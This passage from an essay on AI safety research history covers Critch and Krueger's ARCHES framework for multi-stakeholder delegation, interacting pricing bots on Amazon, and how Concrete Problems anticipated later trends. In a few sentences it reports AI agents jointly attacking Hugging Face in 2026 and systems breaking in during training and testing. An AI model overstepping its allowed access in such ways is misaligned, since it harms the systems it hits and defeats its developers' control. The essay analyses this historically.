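Critch, who had co-written MIRI's agenda, criticized this limit with Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They described the use of AI as delegation and distinguished four cases by the number of people and systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person or a united organization relies on one AI system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people with different aims rely on many systems. They noted that neither the two 2016 agendas nor the reward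 modeling proposal by Leike and colleagues directly addressed systems that serve several stakeholders.

Critch and Krueger argued that even if developers could make one system do what one person wanted, the situation wouldn't stay that simple for long. Outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival groups would try to build their own. This has largely happened, and sooner than their argument required, since companies were selling millions of people access to models before anyone could make a model reliably do what a single person wanted.

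Having many systems creates problems that tests of each one may not reveal. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each rule makes sense for the seller who uses it, but after both programs have updated once, the price has changed by a factor of

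$$0.9983 \times 1.2706 \approx 1.268.$$

The price rose by about 27 percent each round, or nearly elevenfold in ten rounds, and peaked at \$23.7 million. Neither program had a bug or a badly written objective that its owner could have found by testing it in isolation.

Critch and Krueger's own example was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. They also described a slower kind of harm. A business owner hires a firm to arrange her blog so that it ranks well in search results. Her competitors do the same, so she lets the firm choose her headlines. Eventually the firm writes everything and she no longer has any part in her own blog, even though each decision was sensible and nobody misused anything.

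Critch and Krueger acknowledged that people might manage such problems without new technical methods. For example, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But they still favored preparing early, because the world might be too unstable to develop solutions by the time the need was obvious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together in 2026 make the technical part of this concern seem less remote, although they all belonged to one company. Large-scale harm from competing AI agents with many different owners is still mostly a prediction.

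### The direction of development and its order

It would be unfair to blame *Concrete Problems* for neglecting topics that it called urgent, especially since its authors soon returned to some of them. In February 2018, Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report on how criminals and governments might exploit the technology. In 2021, Schulman and Steinhardt joined Hendrycks and Carlini in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which listed reducing deployment hazards alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment.

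*Concrete Problems* also seems to have been right about the direction of development. The trends it named were reinforcement learning, complex environments and autonomy, and all three became more important during 2025 and 2026. The break-ins during training and testing were the kind of accident the paper was about, since nobody at the companies wanted them. But Amodei and colleagues missed that systems that mainly wrote text would become powerful first, and that hundreds of millions of people would use them before autonomous agents were common.

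The order mattered because safety research can come too early. DeepMind's researchers published their test games in 2017, about eight years before agents based on language models became common products. Much of the work on side effects in those years was hard to apply to later pretrained models. Research on harm through words may have come late by comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and it was still unclear then whether AI could out-persuade skilled people.

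It is hard to say how much of that delay the agendas caused. Nobody could have run the persuasion experiments in 2017, because the systems of the time couldn't hold a convincing conversation, and early studies found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people. The neglect of multiple stakeholders is harder to excuse, because Critch and Krueger described the problem before ChatGPT existed, and the booksellers' programs had already gone wrong in 2011 when two sensible rules interacted.
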